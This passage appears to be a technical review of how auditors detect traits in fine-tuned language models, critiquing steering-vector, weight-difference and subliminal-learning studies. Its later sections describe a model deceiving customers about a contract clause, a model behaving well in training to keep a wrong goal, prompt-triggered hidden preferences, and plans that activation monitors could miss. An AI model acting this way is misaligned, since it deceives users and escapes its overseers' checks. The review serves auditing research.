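This is the rescaling edit from the discussion of steering and weights, which amplifies whatever component the activation already has along μ. With c = 0.5, an activation that projects to 2 moves by 1 towards the trait, one that projects to −2 moves by 1 away from it, and one that projects to 0 does not move. Real fine-tuning often differs, since ordinary LoRA adapters mostly add a constant vector. An amplifier would do this only if nearly all activations already had similar projections on μ. Ma and colleagues present a lemma that persona changes have the amplifier form, but the lemma follows almost immediately from assuming that form.

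Their experiments test a way of scoring a model's personality, not these assumptions. They prompt the model towards a trait, away from it and neutrally, then measure where the neutral activations lie between the other two groups along the trait direction. If they lie 60 per cent of the way from the "away" group to the "towards" group, and the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scored those groups' answers at 10 and 90, the model gets 10 + 0.6 × 80 = 58. Over ten rewordings of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B's extraversion score had a standard deviation of 2.5 with this method, compared with 15.3 when the judge scored open-ended answers directly, and 10.5 and 12.8 for two questionnaires. But a stable score can still be wrong, and the four methods gave averages from 43 to 67.

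The neutral activations may also lie off the line through the two groups' averages. If the groups average (0, 0) and (4, 0) and the neutral activations average (2, 3), the method places the neutral activations halfway between the groups, even though they are 3 units off the line. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a curved or context-dependent trait could cause this. An auditor can compute the distance from the line, and can also steer at several strengths to see whether doubling the strength roughly doubles the effect.

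The theory predicts that two traits will combine well if their directions have a cosine of zero or more, and that at least one will weaken if the cosine is negative. This would be easy to test in Qwen3-8B, where 40 of 171 pairs of trait vectors weakened each other. If many of those pairs had positive cosines, that would be evidence against a linear account.

### Is the direction unique?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that if a vector passes every steering test, infinitely many other vectors would pass too, so we cannot tell from the tests which direction represents the trait.

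Their argument uses the Jacobian, J, a table whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the score of token i changes with entry j of the activation. Adding a small steering vector v to the activation changes the scores by about Jv. For example, in a model with two activation entries and two tokens, J might have the rows (1, 2) and (2, 4). The vector v = (1, 1) then changes the scores by (3, 6). The vector n = (2, −1) changes them by (0, 0), so it lies in the null space of J. Adding n to v gives (3, 0), and subtracting it gives (−1, 2). Both also change the scores by (3, 6), although the cosine between them is −0.45.

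Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They built mean-difference vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness at the middle layer, and scored the answers with separate classifiers. They compared pairs of vectors using Cohen's d (the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation) and counted anything below 0.2 as negligible.

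- They added a random perpendicular vector to v. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.
- They repeated this with 50 random vectors per trait. The average d lay between 0.08 and 0.19 in seven of the ten combinations of model and trait, and between 0.24 and 0.29 in the other three.
- They compared v with the leading principal component of the activations. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but d never exceeded 0.26.
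- They moved to new topics and genres. Most effects stayed small, but on the original kind of prompt d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness.

They attribute the last figure to noisy classifiers. This is doubtful because Cohen's d divides by the standard deviation, so noisier scores should make d smaller.

### Does the evidence support the null-space argument?

The Jacobian depends on the prompt. Suppose that on a second prompt its rows are (1, 0) and (2, 0). Then (1, 1) changes the scores by (1, 2), (3, 0) changes them by (3, 6), and (−1, 2) changes them by (−1, −2). These three vectors were interchangeable on the first prompt, but on this one the second has three times the effect of the first, and the third has the opposite effect to the first. Two vectors are equivalent in general only if their difference lies in the Jacobian's null space for every prompt.

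Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that some directions are null for every prompt, meaning that moving an activation along them does not change the model's scores. They argue in an appendix that more prompts would not help, because all prompts respond to the same small set of directions, but they do not measure this. There is some reason to doubt it, because Llama and Qwen normalise the last layer's activation by its length, so stretching that activation does not change the scores. The null direction at that layer is therefore the direction of the activation itself, which is different for every prompt.

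Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the size of the null space, but from the wrong matrix. They counted the directions in which activations varied over 200 prompts, and found 57 to 63 in Llama, out of 4,096, and 116 to 139 in Qwen, out of 2,048. This count describes where activations normally go, not how the later layers would respond to a push in some other direction, and they concede that they did not check whether the two coincide. The count is also low partly because they used only 200 prompts. If they recorded one activation per prompt, as their definitions suggest, the activations could not vary in more than 199 directions. The paper also gives 94 per cent of Llama's dimensions as null, but 57 out of 4,096 would leave 98.6 per cent. All six printed fractions match a division by 1,000 instead of by the number of dimensions.

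The main behavioural test has a simpler problem, which is that the random vectors had length 1 while v kept the length that averaging gave it. If v has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by less than 6 degrees. Gröger and colleagues' trained vectors kept most of their effect under larger rotations, so a turn this small should make little difference whether or not the added vector is null.

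Another appendix reports a fairer version of the test, in which the added vector is as long as v. Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how much this vector changed the next-token scores, which a null vector would leave unchanged. The added vector changed the scores 85 to 105 per cent as much as steering with v did in Qwen, and 54 to 84 per cent as much in Llama, so random perpendicular directions are not null in these models.

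The paper interprets the same data differently, comparing the addition with replacing v by a random vector of the same length. The addition always changes the scores less, with a ratio between 0.47 and 0.73. But a ratio below 1 is expected from geometry alone. Adding a perpendicular vector of the same length as v moves the activation by that length, while swapping v for the vector moves it √2 times as far because it also removes v. If the scores responded equally in every direction, the ratio would be 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. Qwen's five ratios are close to this, between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's are lower, probably because its scores respond more to removing v than to adding a random vector.

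It is also unclear whether both vectors in the principal-component comparison had any effect, because the comparison has no unsteered baseline. Two vectors that both fail to change an answer's sentiment will get similar sentiment scores. A separate experiment does start from zero strength, but it covers only v, with and without a random addition. The cosine of −0.54 in Llama is also less striking than it seems, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary and the same calculation could have returned +0.54.

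The weaker claim, that several quite different vectors can produce the same trait, has better support in other work. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, varying whether the prompt had an instruction, worked examples or an answer already filled in. The vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well. In the work on out-of-context reasoning, separate training runs also produced vectors that worked but had low cosine similarity to each other. Even if the null-space explanation remains unproven, the fact that a vector steers successfully is therefore poor evidence on its own that it is *the* trait direction.

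An auditor can compare two candidate vectors by adding their difference to the model's activations, scaled to a realistic length, on many prompts. If the scores barely change on any prompt, the vectors are equivalent for her purposes; otherwise, she can use the prompts where the scores change to distinguish them. She can also check which vector the activations shift along when the trait appears, which the argument from outputs does not consider.

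### Do both models use the same coordinates?

The numbers in a direction are meaningful only in one model's coordinates. Venkatesh and Kurapath show this for a layer that multiplies its input h by a matrix W. Replacing h with Ah and W with WA⁻¹, for any invertible matrix A, leaves the layer's output unchanged, but a steering vector v would then have to become Av to have the same effect.

Suppose A doubles the first entry of every vector. The perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) then become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6. Whether two traits are perpendicular can therefore depend on the choice of coordinates. Llama and similar models allow fewer changes of coordinates, because they normalise activations by their length inside every layer, and stretching one entry would change that length. They still allow rotations, which preserve every cosine within a model but can make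 a cosine between two models meaningless.

Activation differences, weight differences and borrowed trait vectors all require the two models to share coordinates. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's coordinates and usually changes the weights little, so the assumption is reasonable when the auditor has the right base model. It fails for unrelated models, whose adapters tend to be nearly perpendicular even when trained on the same task. If the auditor doubts the developer's account of the model's origin, she can check whether ΔW is small compared with the weights and whether the two models' activations on ordinary text are close. She can also test whether a vector with a known effect in the supposed base model, such as one for formality, has the same effect in the fine-tuned one.

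### Does the trait need a low-rank change?

WeightWatch and LoRAcles keep only the strongest singular directions of each matrix, so they assume that these few carry the trait. Subliminal learning seemed to offer a reason for this, since Nief and colleagues found that transmission first rose and then fell as the LoRA rank increased, and vanished with full fine-tuning. This table gives the share of answers containing "wolf" when they used the same system prompt in training and testing. The prompts differ mainly in which assistant they name:

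| LoRA rank | "You are Qwen" | "You are Claude" | "You are ChatGPT" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 46.0% | 61.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 65.6% | 97.9% |
| 16 | 22.0% | 75.8% | 97.7% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 74.4% | 95.7% |
| 64 | 46.3% | 67.2% | 85.6% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 42.1% | 17.9% |

The best rank for the wolf preference is 32, 16 or 8, depending on the name in the prompt, so the preference evidently has no natural rank of its own. Nief and colleagues suspect that the best rank depends on how confident the teacher is at the few digits where its preference changes its prediction. A low rank might be enough to copy a confident prediction, while a prediction spread across several digits might require a higher one. They also varied how randomly the teacher picked its numbers. The cat preference transferred best when the teacher always chose the most likely digit, and the eagle preference when it chose more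 randomly. This result hints at their explanation, but they have not tested it directly.

Feng's experiments suggest that low rank isn't strictly necessary, because full fine-tuning also transmitted preferences once there was enough data. The original curve may partly reflect the training settings. LoRA multiplies its update by α/r, where r is the rank and α is a constant the trainer chooses, so raising the rank without raising α shrinks the multiplier. Feng's separate learning rates for each rank can compensate for this.

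Whether a few directions of the finished weight change are enough to produce a trait matters more to an auditor than how the trait got into the weights. One direction per matrix was enough in Nief and colleagues' low-rank students, although the singular values did not drop sharply after the first. An auditor should therefore keep only the top few directions and check whether the behaviour survives, instead of judging from the singular values. This test requires a prompt that brings out the behaviour. Without one, the auditor can still repeat the reading with more directions and check whether the result changes.

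### Is the trait active on the test inputs?

A model can store a trait that its answers do not show. The students trained with the ChatGPT prompt at rank 8 named wolves in 97.9 per cent of answers under that prompt, 13.0 per cent with no system prompt and 0.9 per cent under Qwen's default system prompt. Before fine-tuning, the figure was 8.9 per cent. An auditor who tested such a student only with the default prompt might conclude that it had an aversion to wolves.

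Nief and colleagues investigated what the prompt does by copying activations from a student, answering under the Qwen prompt it had trained with, into the original model, which had the ChatGPT prompt. They copied only the MLP outputs from the first half of the layers, and only at chosen tokens. Copying at many different tokens gave the original model the animal preference, but copying at the last token before the answer did not, which suggests that attention has to carry the signal forward from an earlier token. In the student, then, the familiar name seems to trigger a signal that would work almost anywhere in the prompt.

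Besides a name, the switch can be the markers that separate the turns of a conversation, which appear in every chat. When students trained with an empty system prompt, the effect depended on these markers, and training without them removed it.

Methods that compare answers work only when the switch is on, while methods that read weights work either way. Methods that read activations may also work with the switch off, since the Activation Difference Lens found cat words in a subliminal student on ordinary web text. A simple precaution is to keep the chat format in place and test with several system prompts, including any the developer is likely to have used in training.

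The scoring can also hide an active trait. Nief and colleagues counted exact words, such as "wolf" and "dragonfly", so their count excluded the wolverine, which students of a wolf-loving teacher often named, and bees, which students of a dragonfly-loving teacher often liked.

### Is the trait in the weights at all?

The teacher in a subliminal learning experiment has a preference for cats that comes entirely from its system prompt, and its weights are identical to the base model's. Comparing the two sets of weights would therefore correctly give a difference of zero.

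Reasoning can have the same effect without anyone writing the trait into a prompt. A company might fine-tune a model to plan better and then put it in charge of meeting a sales target. The model reads that customers rarely check one clause of the contract, and reasons that misdescribing the clause would raise sales. Since fine-tuning may have taught it only to plan better, and nothing about deception, the cosine between ΔW and an "evil" weight vector could be close to zero.

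The case is different if training has also changed what the model aims for. The paper that proposed contrastive weight steering predicts that most serious misalignment will be of this kind until AI systems are broadly superintelligent. In one scenario, training makes a model care slightly more about some wrong goal, and the model then behaves well during training in order to keep that goal. The change would be in the weights, so comparing weights might reveal it before the model acted on it. This is reasonable to expect, but the paper's experiments do not test it because they used models trained on openly bad behaviour.

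Activation monitoring has an advantage here because activations change as the model reasons, but the monitor would have to run on the reasoning itself. Activations averaged over the opening words of web pages would miss a plan that forms three pages into a task. An experimenter can test whether a harmful choice depends on run-time reasoning by giving the base model the same task and documents. If the base model makes the same choice, the fine-tuning is probably not the cause. The experimenter can also replace the model's written reasoning with a neutral passage and let it choose again, although a model may do some of its reasoning without writing it down.

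### Traits that people cannot label

Mean differences, regression and contrastive weight vectors all require examples sorted by whether they show the trait, so the person or model sorting them has to be able to recognise it. Flattery is usually recognisable, but it is much harder to tell when a model gives slightly worse advice because good advice would work against its goals.

Suppose blatant harm adds (1, 0) to an activation and subtle harm adds (0, 1). A judge who can see only blatant harm sorts answers by whether they contain it. If half the answers in each group contain subtle harm, the group averages are (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5). The mean difference is (1, 0), which is perpendicular to the subtle-harm direction and cannot detect subtle harm. If subtle harm occurs in 80 per cent of the blatantly harmful answers and 20 per cent of the others, the mean difference is (1, 0.6), and its cosine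 with the subtle-harm direction is 0.51. A direction built from harm the judge recognises can therefore detect harm the judge misses only if the two tend to occur together or the model represents them in similar ways.

Methods that compare two models don't require this sorting, but someone still has to interpret the words or steered answers they produce, which could be hard for a subtle trait such as a slight bias in financial advice.

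Researchers can test part of this assumption by building a direction from blatant examples and trying it on a model organism with a subtler version of the trait. The contrastive weight steering experiments included a similar test, using harmful requests disguised as maths problems. But someone had to think of those requests first, so success on them is only weak evidence about traits nobody has thought to look for.
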